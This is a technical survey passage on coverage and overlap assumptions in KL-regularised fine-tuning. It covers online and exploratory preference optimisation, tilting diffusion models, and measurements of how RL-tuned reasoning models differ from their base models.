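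### What the on-policy experiments measure

In their main chat experiment, Kim and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a reward model that labelled two responses per prompt. The starting model had a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0. On-policy DPO raised this to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three rounds, while three passes through data from the starting model raised it to 41.3%. On TL;DR, averaged over five runs, on-policy DPO kept improving for five rounds, whereas repeated passes over the first round's data stopped helping after the first pass.

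These results agree with the theory but do not isolate the effect of coverage. On-policy training received new labels each round, so after three rounds it had seen three times as many labelled pairs as offline training. A fairer control would sample the same number of fresh pairs from the starting model. The offline policy scored higher on some other tests, including TruthfulQA (57.2% versus 55.5%).

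Updating the sampler is different from updating the reference model in the KL penalty. REBEL, a method that fits reward differences, penalises distance from the previous round's policy, so each round tilts an already tilted distribution. In the three-output example with β = 0.2, the rare output has 6.6% of the probability after one tilt, 59% after two and 95% after three. In the chat experiment, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A variant that subtracts part of the reward already learned reached 44.1% in the fifth round. These differences are small but in the predicted direction.

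### When the good output never appears

Coverage cannot improve until the model samples an output worth favouring. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* using an example with two outputs. The good output has reward 1 and probability e^(−1/(8β)) under the reference model, and the other has reward 1/2. At β = 0.01, the good output's probability is 3.7 × 10^(−6). After 134,000 rounds of two samples each, there is still a 37% chance that it has never appeared.

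In that case, every comparison is between two copies of the common output. The DPO loss is then the same for every policy, so the learner may keep the reference model indefinitely. The reference model has an objective value of 0.50, compared with 0.875 for the exact tilt. Generating responses from the current policy does not help, because the current policy is still the reference model. The number of comparisons online DPO needs before it starts to learn is therefore exponential in 1/β, as it is for offline DPO.

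*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* reports examples of this bottleneck. A 7-billion-parameter model that initially produced a rewarded string about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 training steps, then learned to produce it reliably. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that started at about 0.5% never learned. On a mathematics task, a base model stalled near 10% accuracy, but reached about 85% when reinforcement learning followed supervised training on the correct derivation. The coverage needed for learning surely depends on the number of samples per step, and the two models in the string task differ in more than coverage.

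### Coverability and optimism

The two-output problem is hard only for a learner that waits for the good output to appear by chance. A learner that deliberately tried the other output would find it at once. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced coverability to describe how hard a problem is when the learner can choose its data. For whole responses, the coverability of a policy class Π is

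the minimum over μ of the largest π(y)/μ(y), for any π in Π and any output y.

Here μ can be any distribution, and the learner does not need to know it. The best μ gives each output a probability proportional to the highest probability that any policy in the class gives it, so coverability equals the sum of these highest probabilities over all outputs. In the two-output problem, coverability is at most 2 if the class contains only the reference model and the tilt.

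The three-output example shows which quantities belong to the reference model, the current policy and the class.

| Quantity | What it depends on | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio of any policy to π_ref | Reference model and policy class | 1,000 |
| Largest ratio of the tilt to π_ref | Reference model and target | 66 |
| Largest ratio of the tilt to the policy after one update | Current policy and target | 2.6 |
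| Coverability of all policies | Policy class | 3 |

Kim and colleagues' threshold, C(B), accounts for the worst sampler within a distance B of the target, so it depends on the features and the class as well as the reference model.

Xie and colleagues exploit coverability with exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), which adds a term to the DPO loss so that the total is lower when the policy gives less probability to the reference model's outputs. For an exact tilt, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y) − β log Z, and β log Z is the highest objective available under reward r. Among policies that fit the comparisons equally well, XPO therefore favours one whose implicit reward implies that a high objective is achievable. This is a form of optimism, because either the implied objective is correct or the next samples disprove it. In the two-output problem, the DPO loss ties but the extra term selects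 the tilt, so the next sample is almost certainly the good output.

XPO's loss after T rounds is at most of order √(coverability/T), times factors for the reward range and the size of the policy class. The bound has no factor of e^(1/β). Like Jia and colleagues' DPO theorem, the XPO theorem assumes that every policy's absolute log ratio is at most V/β, but only V enters the bound. For language models, coverability is small only if the policy class is restrictive, since for the class of all policies it equals the number of possible responses. XPO's training objective is also non-convex, so an optimiser may not find its minimum.

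The experimental evidence for XPO is weak. After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter model, XPO's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 29.4%, compared with 27.3% for iterative DPO, but Xie and colleagues report that separate training runs can differ by 3 to 4 points. They also set the optimism term to zero in the last round and drew both responses from the current policy, whereas the main theorem assumes that one comes from the reference model.

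Optimism may be unnecessary when β is large. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses optimism to show that the total loss over T rounds grows only as log T. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) obtains the same rate by sampling from the current best estimate, because exact tilts have bounded density ratios. But in the two-output problem with small β, a learner that relies on chance to explore can lose a constant amount per round for about e^(1/(8β)) rounds, so the factor multiplying log T must be exponentially large in 1/β.

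### Few labels but many samples

Good coverability can reduce the number of labels needed, but the model must still produce the responses worth labelling. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count labels and sampled responses separately. Their algorithms can access a response and its features only by sampling it, either from the reference model or, in a less restrictive version, from any linear softmax policy.

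They construct a problem with one hidden response that earns a high reward. The learner can search over parameters for a policy that favours it, which takes exponentially many attempts in the number of features, or it can draw from the reference model until the response appears. Unless the learner labels at least an eighth of all possible responses, the number of samples it needs is at least of order

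the smallest of C∞, e^(1/(2β)) and e^(β²d/2),

where C∞ is the tilt's worst-case coefficient, d is the number of features and rewards have a range of 1. Kim and colleagues say that any learner starting from a poor reference model needs roughly as many samples as its coverage constant. This is right for generated responses but not for labels. The bound can also be modest. At β = 0.05 it reaches 22,000 only with 8,000 features or more, and with 4,096 it is at most about 170.

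Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, nearly separates the number of labels needed from the number of samples needed. It draws many pairs from the reference model but requests rewards only when a pair's feature difference is sufficiently new. It then explores with a tilt of the reference model that ignores predicted rewards in poorly known directions. This keeps the density ratio near C∞ for most prompts, so rejection sampling can generate the responses. The number of labels depends on d, β and the target loss, while C∞ multiplies only the number of samples.

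Even after training, each response from the final policy takes about C∞ reference samples, which is practical when C∞ is 66 but not when it is a million. Foster and colleagues prove that methods such as XPO, which explore only with policies from the softmax class, cannot in general be efficient in both labels and computation. Exploring token by token can replace the whole-response ratio with a token-level one if the optimal policy also has a linear softmax form at each token. For a 100-token response with a ratio of 2 at every step, this reduces the ratio from 2^100 to 2.

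### What a small loss implies about coverage

Once the current policy is nearly optimal, KL regularisation guarantees that it covers the target. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, prove that, for rewards between 0 and R,

E_π*[π*(y)/π(y)] ≤ 1 + κ × (J(π*) − J(π))/β,

where J is the penalised objective and κ is approximately e^(2R/β). The left-hand side is the average coverage coefficient with the current policy in the denominator.

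The penalised loss equals β KL(π ‖ π*), as in the derivation of the tilt, so a small loss means a small KL. Let u = π*/π. The coefficient minus one is the average of (u − 1)² under π, and the KL is the average of u − 1 − log u. The quantity (u − 1)² is at most κ times (u − 1 − log u) when u is at most e^(2R/β). To keep u within this limit, Huang, Li and colleagues exclude every policy whose log ratio to π_ref exceeds R/β in absolute value. They call this a filter rather than an assumption because the exact tilt always passes it. Applying it to a large network, however, would require checking every possible response.

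Without regularisation, the property fails. If two outputs have rewards of 1 and 0.999, a policy that always gives the second loses only 0.001 in reward, but its coverage coefficient is infinite because it never produces the best output.

The bound is loose. In the three-output example, the policy after one update has a loss of 0.0035, and the inequality limits its coefficient to about 380, but the actual value is 1.07. Huang, Li and colleagues use the result to argue that a developer with several existing reward models should collect data with the policy that has the highest objective, since exploiting it also helps exploration. They also prove that offline learning from the data of a successful online learner eventually has a loss of order 1/√T, which depends on the complexity of the policy class only through a logarithm. With R = 1 and β = 0.2, the average online loss must first fall to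 about 0.00001, which at XPO's rate takes about 12 billion rounds times the coverability.

A model can also cover the tilt without covering every correct answer. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), DAPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reduced the share of problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 256 attempts from 51.2% to 48.3%. The paper's own method reduced it to 47.5%, though it gave the highest accuracy on single attempts. Giving the model trained with that method instructions that encouraged different behaviours brought the share back up to 50.8%. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 63.3% to 64.2% under DAPO. However, training also cut the share of responses that exceeded the length limit from 21.6% to 1.2%, which could hide a narrowing of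 the model's approaches.

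## Overlap assumptions for diffusion models

Most image generators are diffusion models, which turn noise into an image by removing the noise gradually. To train one, developers mix an image x with Gaussian noise z,

y = a x + σz, with a² + σ² = 1,

at noise levels from σ = 0, the clean image, to σ = 1, pure noise. A network learns to predict z from y. The best possible prediction also gives the score, −E[z | y]/σ, which is the gradient of the log density of noised images at y. The score points towards inputs that are more probable at that noise level. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and takes many small steps guided by the score, usually adding a little fresh noise at each one. The sequence of states from noise to image is a generation path. Flow-matching models, a closely related family, learn a velocity that contains the same information as the score, and developers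 usually run them without fresh noise.

Papers on diffusion models often absorb β into the reward. Below, r is the reward divided by β, so the tilted distribution is proportional to p(x) exp(r(x)), where p is the reference distribution.

### Overlap of images and overlap of paths

Two diffusion models can overlap in the images they produce or in the paths by which they produce them. Raters see only the images, but an image's probability is hard to compute because it sums over every path that leads there. Path probabilities are easier, because each step adds Gaussian noise to a mean that the network supplies. If two samplers both add noise of variance η and their means differ by a vector m, the KL divergence for that step is |m|²/(2η). Summing over ever shorter steps leads to Girsanov's theorem. For two processes with the same starting distribution,

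KL between paths = ½ E[∫ |u_t|² dt],

where u_t is the difference between their drifts (their average directions of motion) divided by the noise coefficient. The expectation is over the tuned model's paths.

As Lu states it, the theorem requires both processes to have the same noise coefficient, because a path's noise level can be determined from the size of its fluctuations. If one sampler's noise has a standard deviation 10% larger than the other's in each of 16,384 coordinates, the KL is about 159 nats for one step and 7,900 for 50 steps. In the limit of infinitely many steps, the two path distributions are mutually singular.

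Overlap of paths guarantees overlap of images. An image's density ratio is the average of the path density ratio over the reference paths that end in that image, and averaging cannot raise the KL or either coverage coefficient. The converse fails because, with exact scores, the same model run at two noise settings can produce the same distribution of images from mutually singular distributions over paths.

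The exact tilt has no such gap, because its path ratio is exp(r(x))/Z, which depends only on the final image x. Among paths that end in a given image, it therefore has the same distribution as the reference model, a property that Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call bridge preservation in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*. For any other tuned model, the path KL equals the image KL plus the average divergence between the tuned and reference distributions over paths, conditional on the final image. A penalty on the path KL therefore also penalizes changes to the paths that leave the distribution of images unchanged.

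### Why the starting noise must not matter

Girsanov's formula makes fine-tuning a control problem. One adds a drift to the sampler and maximises the expected value of r minus the path KL. If the starting noise keeps its usual distribution, however, the solution is generally not the tilt. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, show that the starting noise x₀ and final image x₁ then have the joint distribution

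p(x₀, x₁) exp(r(x₁))/Z(x₀),

where Z(x₀) is the average of exp(r) over the images that the reference model generates from x₀. Each starting point has its own normalising constant. The tuned model can favour better images among those reachable from a given x₀, but it cannot start more often from promising noise.

A one-dimensional example shows the size of this bias. Let x₀ and x₁ be standard normal with correlation c, and let r(x) = bx. Given x₀, the image x₁ has mean cx₀ and variance 1 − c², so tilting moves its mean by (1 − c²)b. The tuned model therefore produces N((1 − c²)b, 1) instead of the intended N(b, 1). At c = 0.8, the mean moves by 36% of the intended amount. At c = 1, which corresponds to a sampler without fresh noise, fine-tuning has no effect.

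Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' remedy is to add enough fresh noise early in generation to make the image independent of the starting noise. This memoryless condition makes Z(x₀) constant. For a common flow-matching schedule, with t = 0 at pure noise and t = 1 at the image, the noise coefficient is √(2(1 − t)/t), which goes to infinity at the start. Other memoryless schedules exist, but according to Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Fine-Tuning and Sampling with Diffusion and Flow Models*, only fine-tuning with this one lets developers run the model afterwards with any amount of noise, including none. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) extends the training loss to other schedules, but describes the memoryless schedule as a sufficient condition for removing the bias.

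Uehara and colleagues instead let the starting distribution change and include its KL in the penalty. In the one-dimensional example, the best starting distribution is N(cb, 1), which adds exactly the missing c²b to the mean of the image. This requires a second model to generate the starting noise and an estimate of how good the images from each starting point will be. The 2026 paper also describes a thermodynamic formulation that works with any noise schedule. It specifies a reward at every noise level, ending in r for clean images, and trains the sampler to match the resulting sequence of tilts, the first of which must be easy to sample.

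Mammadov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *WTF?!*, object that all this requires developers to convert a flow into a diffusion, tune it and convert it back, mainly because Girsanov's theorem makes the path KL easy to compute. They replace the KL with the effort needed to steer each sample away from its usual path. Their method moves images towards higher reward instead of reweighting them as a tilt does. This effort can be finite even when the move ends at an image that the reference model almost never produces, so limiting it does not by itself limit the density ratio.

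### What the analyses assume

Matching noise and memorylessness make the control problem equivalent to tilting. Further assumptions ensure that the tilt exists and that one can compute or trust it. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, study which tilts a sampler can reach efficiently, and Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning*, build a large tilt from small ones.

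| Assumption | Example | Step it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Z is finite | Lu | Normalising p(x) exp(r(x)) |
| Reward grows at most linearly | Pachebat and colleagues | Exchanging a derivative and an integral to get the tilted score |
| Reward has a gradient | Domingo-Enrich and colleagues (2024) | Starting the backward equation that supplies the training signal |
| Reference images lie in a bounded region | Moitra and colleagues | Making Z finite for any continuous reward, and sampling in polynomial time |
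| Log density of the reference is strongly concave | Domingo-Enrich and colleagues (2026) | Bounding the training signal along the path |
| Scores are exact | Moitra and colleagues | Computing a tilted score from the reference score |
| Scores are accurate on average under the reference | Lu | Bounding the KL between the true and learned reference processes |
| Reward is accurate on the reference model's support | Uehara and colleagues | Treating a tilt by the learned reward as a good target |

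The first assumption can fail even for a normal distribution. If p is N(0, 1) and r(x) = x²/2, the reward cancels the decay of the density, and Z is infinite. A reward that grows linearly can also make Z infinite. In the earlier example with exponentially distributed rewards, Z is finite only for β above 1. Strong concavity rules out reference distributions with several peaks. The 2026 paper acknowledges that this is a strong condition for fine-tuning, but argues that paths need only spend most of their time in regions where it holds locally.

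None of these assumptions requires a small coverage coefficient. This matters most for the last one. Uehara and colleagues argue that the KL penalty keeps the tuned model within the reference model's support, where a learned reward tends to be accurate. But they cite a bound on the mean squared error under the reference distribution, so the argument also needs a bound on C, as it does for language models.

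### Tilting a Gaussian

A Gaussian reference distribution shows how large C can be. Let p be N(0, I), with independent standard normal coordinates, and let r(x) = b·x. Completing the square gives

−|x|²/2 + b·x = −|x − b|²/2 + |b|²/2,

so Z = exp(|b|²/2), and the tilt is N(b, I). The reward moves the mean by b and leaves the spread alone. The density ratio is w(x) = exp(b·x − |b|²/2). Averaging log w and w under the tilt gives

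KL = |b|²/2 and C = exp(|b|²).

The worst-case coefficient C∞ is infinite for any nonzero b, because b·x has no upper limit.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model used in several of these papers, represents a 512-by-512-pixel image as 16,384 latent numbers. Treating these as independent normal variables is unrealistic, but the dimension is realistic. Moving each coordinate by 0.1, a tenth of its standard deviation, makes |b|² equal to 163.84. The KL is then 82 nats and C is about 10^71. The coverage profile is also poor, since 84% of the tilted samples have a density ratio above 10^30.

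The shift is geometrically small, with a length of 12.8, while two independent reference samples are typically 181 apart. Its effect on reward is large because every coordinate moves in the direction the reward favours. The mean reward rises by 12.8 standard deviations, measured under the reference model. A shift of 12.8 in a single coordinate would give the same KL and the same C. Coverage is poor here because small changes add up over many dimensions.

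### Sampling a linear tilt

Best-of-N or rejection sampling would be hopeless for this tilt, but a diffusion sampler can reach it directly if it has the right score. For any reward, Lu shows that the score of the noised tilt is the reference score plus the gradient of log h(y), where

h(y) = E[exp(r(x)) | y]

averages over the clean images that could lie behind y. This average is usually intractable. Moitra and colleagues point out that for a linear reward, a simple formula replaces it.

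Noising the tilted distribution gives a density at y proportional to

∫ p(x) exp(b·x − |y − ax|²/(2σ²)) dx.

Let y′ = y + (σ²/a)b. Expanding |y′ − ax|² shows that

b·x − |y − ax|²/(2σ²) = b·y/a − |y′ − ax|²/(2σ²) + constant.

The term b·y/a does not depend on x, so it comes outside the integral. What remains inside is the noised reference density at y′. The noised tilt is therefore proportional to exp(b·y/a) p_σ(y′), where p_σ is the reference density at noise level σ. Taking the gradient of its logarithm gives the score-shift identity:

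tilted score at y = b/a + reference score at y + (σ²/a)b.

For the Gaussian, the reference score at y is −y at every noise level. The identity gives −(y − ab), the score of N(ab, I), as expected.

A sampler can thus sample from the tilted distribution, without training or rejecting samples, by running the reference network on shifted inputs and adding a constant vector. Moitra and colleagues prove that, given exact scores and images in a bounded region, this takes time polynomial in the dimension, the size of the region and the inverse of the allowed error. The error is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far samples would have to move to match the target. The time bound includes neither the size of the tilt nor C. The theorem does not cover Gaussians, which are unbounded, but the identity still applies to them.

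### Tilts that are hard to sample

Quadratic rewards can be far harder. Moitra and colleagues prove this with the partition problem, which asks whether one can split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Let the reference model produce lists of d signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its scores are easy to compute because the signs are independent. Write w for the vector of numbers and set

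r(x) = −(d + 5)(w·x)².

A list of signs solves the problem when w·x = 0, which gives it a reward of zero. Every other list has a reward of −(d + 5) or less, which is low enough to outweigh their number. If a solution exists, more than 99% of samples from the tilt are therefore solutions. An efficient sampler for all such tilts would solve the partition problem efficiently, and so every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

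The matrix in this reward has rank one, so the reward depends on x only through the number w·x. The proof needs w to have enormous entries, so it does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of those entries, although Moitra and colleagues doubt that one exists for these rewards in general.

The two examples show that poor overlap does not always make sampling hard. Good overlap makes sampling easy, because rejection sampling takes about C∞ draws, so hard cases must have poor overlap. For example, when 100 numbers have only one solution and its mirror image, C is 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29. But the Gaussian tilt has an even larger C, 10^71, and is easy to sample.

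Changing the sign of the reward can also make the problem easier. For a positive quadratic reward, ½|Lx|², Moitra and colleagues use the fact that exp(½|Lx|²) is the average of exp(z·Lx) over standard normal vectors z. The tilt is therefore a mixture of linear tilts. Their algorithm samples z from the mixing distribution and then applies the score-shift identity. Sampling z requires estimating a normalising constant at every point of a grid, so the running time grows exponentially with the rank of L. The method is efficient when the rank is a small constant, and they prove that no efficient method exists for arbitrary rank unless NP problems can be solved efficiently.

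### Score errors under the tilt

These sampling results assume exact scores, but a trained network's scores are accurate only on average over noised reference images. Moitra and colleagues leave the effect of score errors as an open question, noting that a sampler for the tilted distribution may evaluate the network on very different inputs.

In the Gaussian example, a score network can be accurate under the reference distribution and badly wrong under the tilt. Let s = b·x/|b| be the position of an image along the direction of the tilt. Under the reference distribution, s exceeds 6 about once in a billion samples. Suppose the network's score is wrong by 10 when s exceeds 6 and exact otherwise. Its mean squared error is then about 10^(−7) under the reference distribution. Under the tilt, s has mean 12.8 and standard deviation 1, so it exceeds 6 in nearly every sample and the mean squared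 error is about 100. The change-of-distribution inequality allows for still larger errors, and guarantees an average error below 0.1 under the tilt only if the mean squared error under the reference distribution is below about 10^(−73).

Noise reduces the mismatch between the two distributions. At noise level σ the coefficient is exp(a²|b|²), which falls from 10^71 for clean images to about 5 at a = 0.1. The score-shift identity loses this benefit because it evaluates the network at y + (σ²/a)b. When y comes from the noised tilt, these inputs follow the noised reference distribution tilted by b/a, which grows as noise increases. At a = 0.1 the inputs have mean 10b, and their average coverage coefficient relative to ordinary noised images is about 10^7115. The exact-score assumption therefore covers inputs far outside the network's training data.

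Fine-tuning by control is less exposed to score errors. One can define the reference distribution as whatever the trained network generates under the memoryless schedule. If the starting noise and the final image are still independent, the solution to the control problem is the exact tilt of that distribution. Score errors then do not bias the tilt relative to the reference model, but they do make the reference model's images differ from real ones. The tilt can make a once-in-a-billion defect common if the reward favours it.

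### Tilting in small steps

Even with good scores, learning a strong tilt from reference samples is difficult. One could weight each sample by exp(r) and train on the weighted set, but n weighted samples are worth roughly n/C ordinary ones, so at C = 10^71 a single sample would dominate any practical dataset. *Discrete Tilt Matching* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for language models that generate text by filling in masked words. According to the paper, direct reweighting has high variance and causes mode collapse, in which a model produces only a few kinds of output.

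Their remedy is to divide the tilt into small steps. At each step, the current model generates samples, a weight of exp(r/N) tilts them slightly, and the next model learns from the reweighted samples. After N exact steps, the weights multiply to the full exp(r). In the Gaussian example, each step moves the mean by b/N and has a coefficient of exp(|b|²/N²). With N = 13, the coefficient is 2.6, so each step keeps the equivalent of 38% of its samples. Moitra and colleagues use the same method to estimate normalising constants, multiplying many modest ratios instead of estimating one huge average.

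For small steps, Pachebat and colleagues do not need exponential weights at all. They derive the update

new score at y = old score at y + (1/N) Cov(g, r(x) | y),

with an error of order 1/N². Here g = (ax − y)/σ² is the gradient with respect to y of the log probability of getting y by noising x. The covariance is over the clean images that could lie behind y. If images with above-average reward lie in some direction, the score turns that way. The method uses only the reward's values, not its gradient. For the Gaussian, the covariance is exactly ab at every step, so the updates add up to the correct tilted score with no approximation error. Pachebat and colleagues' experiment covers only a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians.

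In *Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning*, Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo (2025) derive a similar equation for the velocity of a flow and apply it to Stable Diffusion 1.5. One version of their method eliminates the error from finite steps if training reaches the exact optimum, but large steps still produce high-variance estimates. They warn that errors compound if each round of training stops short of its optimum. Importance weights can correct some of these errors. The effective number of samples can guide the choice of step size, although calculating it often takes a lot of computation.

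Small steps also help with score errors, because each new network trains on samples close to those it will generate. But the steps provide no new information about the true reward, and the final tilt has the same C relative to the original preference data.

Training can stall even when successive distributions are close. Suppose the reference model produces one kind of image with probability 10^(−12), and r is 40 for that kind and 0 for everything else. The full tilt produces it almost every time. If the tilt is divided into 40 equal steps, C never exceeds 1.3 at any step. But a million images per step would almost never include the rare kind, so training would stall at the start, as online DPO can in the two-output problem. The Gaussian tilt avoids this problem because every batch contains some images slightly better than average in the direction of b.

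## How well language models meet the assumptions

A developer with access to both the tuned model and the reference model can estimate their KL divergence and coverage profile by computing the log ratio, log π(y) − log π_ref(y), for responses sampled from the tuned model. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses a less noisy method, computing the full KL between the two next-token distributions at each position and averaging over tokens. Comparing this per-token average with the theorems requires multiplying it by the response length.

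Sampling cannot find the largest density ratio, because a thousand samples provide no information about a response that the tuned model gives once in a million attempts, and that response's ratio could be anything. The average coefficient C is nearly as hard to estimate. Suppose the log ratios are normally distributed with a mean of 16.3 nats, the KL that Chang and colleagues measured for PPO on TL;DR summaries. The reciprocal of the density ratio must average 1 under the tuned model, so the variance must be twice the mean. C is then e^32.6, or about 10^14. Half of that average comes from responses with a log ratio above 49, which the model produces about six times in a billion. An estimate from a thousand samples would typically be about a hundred times too low.

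These measurements apply to the trained policy. Nobody can measure the exact tilt's coverage this way, because that tilt depends on the unknown true reward. A developer can use samples from the reference model to estimate the coverage of the tilt defined by the learned reward, but the estimate will miss any high-reward outputs that don't appear in the samples.

### From token changes to response ratios

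The KL values reported earlier for 2.8-billion-parameter summarisation models, including HyPO, ranged from 16 to 69 nats. Chang and colleagues' summaries had up to 53 tokens, so their PPO model's KL of 16.3 nats is about 0.3 per token, and their DPO model's 37.3 nats is about 0.7. On a geometric average, the PPO model assigns each token it writes 1.4 times the reference model's probability, and the DPO model assigns each of its tokens twice the reference model's probability. Over a whole summary, these modest ratios multiply to about 10^7 and 10^16.

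Researchers have mostly compared reasoning models with their base models token by token. Reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer or runs the code. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared the open model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions tuned on mathematics, one using DAPO without a KL penalty and the other, SimpleRL, using a more conservative algorithm. The tuned models answered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the team measured the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence from the base model at each token. JS divergence is the average KL from each model's next-token distribution to the midpoint of the two. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

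The JS divergence stays finite for truncated distributions, where the KL divergence can be infinite, but it can never exceed log 2, so it can't show how large the density ratio is. Suppose the tuned model gives one of two possible tokens a probability of 90%. Lowering the base model's probability for that token from 0.1% to one in a billion raises the density ratio from 900 to 900 million, but raises the JS divergence only from 0.522 to 0.526.

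The team also tested how much the changed tokens matter. They let the base model write a response but took the next token from the tuned model wherever the two models diverged strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per response raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to 25%, matching SimpleRL. Matching DAPO's 44% took about 280 replacements. When the team instead inserted base-model tokens into the tuned models' responses, about 29 tokens for SimpleRL or 173 for DAPO removed nearly all of the gain.

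These counts give a rough estimate of the density ratios that the theorems use. Suppose that the tuned model gives each changed token twice the base model's probability and that the two models agree everywhere else. The density ratio of a whole response is then 2^38, or about 3 × 10^11, for SimpleRL and 2^280, or about 10^84, for DAPO. If C is that large, guaranteeing an average reward error of 0.1 under the tuned model requires a mean squared error under the reference model of about 4 × 10^(−14) for SimpleRL and 5 × 10^(−87) for DAPO, so neither bound is informative. Coverage of whole responses can therefore be extremely poor even when tuning changes only a few percent of positions.

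Coverage of answers looks much better. SimpleRL solves AIME 2024 problems about three times as often as the base model, and DAPO about five times as often. The ratio for a single problem can be much larger than these averages, but a base model that succeeds in 8% of attempts already produces many correct answers for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

### Familiar tokens and unfamiliar responses

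RLVR usually favours tokens that the base model already ranked highly. At positions with a high JS divergence, the Qwen Pilot Team found that the tuned model's most probable token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairs of models on responses written by the base model. The most probable tokens differed at 1% to 4% of positions. According to the paper's text, the tuned model's most probable token was always among the base model's top five, but its table lists exceptions at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions. At the higher rate, a response of 1,000 tokens has about a 70% chance of containing at least one exception.

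Akgül and colleagues then replaced the base model's token with the tuned model's most probable token wherever the two differed, which reproduced the tuned model's accuracy exactly. This match was inevitable, because both models always chose their most probable token in this test, so the procedure wrote out the tuned model's own response. The researchers nevertheless treat it as evidence that the replaced tokens cause the gain. Their other tests are more informative. Random replacements did not help, while using the tuned model's most probable tokens only where the base model was uncertain recovered the whole gain for one pair of models and part of it for the others.

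In one study, models trained without reinforcement learning, on a few hundred responses from the base model, matched or exceeded full RLVR on mathematics benchmarks. This would be hard to explain if the base model did not already cover good solutions to such problems.

Some algorithms move the tuned model further from the base model. The algorithm in *Rebellious Student* (2026) makes a token with a base probability below 0.001 the top-ranked token more than ten times as often as the methods it was compared with. If the tuned model gives such a token a probability of one half, that token alone multiplies the density ratio by more than 500.

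A response made entirely of plausible tokens can still have a very large density ratio. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that the base model's distribution already includes the reasoning of RLVR models. Part of their evidence is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. They sampled 16 responses from each model to each of two AIME problems. The tuned model's responses had perplexities under the base model similar to those of the base model's own more typical responses. This is good evidence that the reasoning was not unusual for the base model, at least on those two problems, but it does not bound the density ratio, which also depends on the tuned model's probabilities and on response length.

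Small per-token changes in probability can produce very large density ratios over long responses. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured how ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model given unusually long RLVR training, scored solutions written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1. On olympiad problems that only the tuned model solved, training reduced the perplexity of these solutions from 1.41 to 1.28. That is a log ratio of only 0.097 nats per token, but over 1,000 tokens it gives a density ratio of 10^42. Since R1 wrote the solutions, this is not an estimate of ProRL's KL from its starting model.

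### What pass@k can detect

Repeated sampling is a way to measure coverage of answers without computing density ratios. The metric pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses passes the check. If each response to a problem passes with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Here p is the total probability of all passing responses, whatever their wording or reasoning. For a target policy that always answers correctly, the answer-level density ratio is 1/p, so pass@k measures the answer-level coverage described in the section on response length.

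If a model attempts a problem k times and its success rate p is far below 1/k, it will probably never succeed. If p = 1/k, there is about a 63% chance of at least one success, but if p is a hundredth of that, the chance is only 1%. After k failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is about 3/k. A problem that a model never solves in 256 attempts could still have a success rate of 1%, while one that it never solves in 16,384 attempts probably has a rate below 0.02%. Neither number of failures is enough to distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in 10^100, although the difference could decide whether reinforcement learning ever finds the answer.

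A large k also makes it more likely that a lucky guess counts as a success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning by hand for AIME problems that models solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems (excluding an ambiguous case), and the tuned model had at least one for four of six. This small sample suggests that most of the rare successes were genuine.

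Coverage also depends on the sampling settings. Yue and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 with top-p = 0.95, so their pass@k measures coverage under a truncated sampler, which can be worse than coverage under the full model.

### Gains and losses after training

Yue and colleagues compared base and tuned models on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The tuned models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points with 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256. Adding a small KL penalty left single-attempt accuracy about the same and lowered pass@128, so it did not prevent such losses.

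These losses do not violate the overlap assumption, which requires the reference model to cover what the tuned model produces but allows the tuned model to lose some of what the reference model can do. Problems that only the tuned model solves are the evidence against the assumption. Wu and colleagues counted these problems as well as the losses, using up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. The table combines mathematics and other tasks for three models, but for OLMo-2 it covers only mathematics, with 256 attempts per problem.

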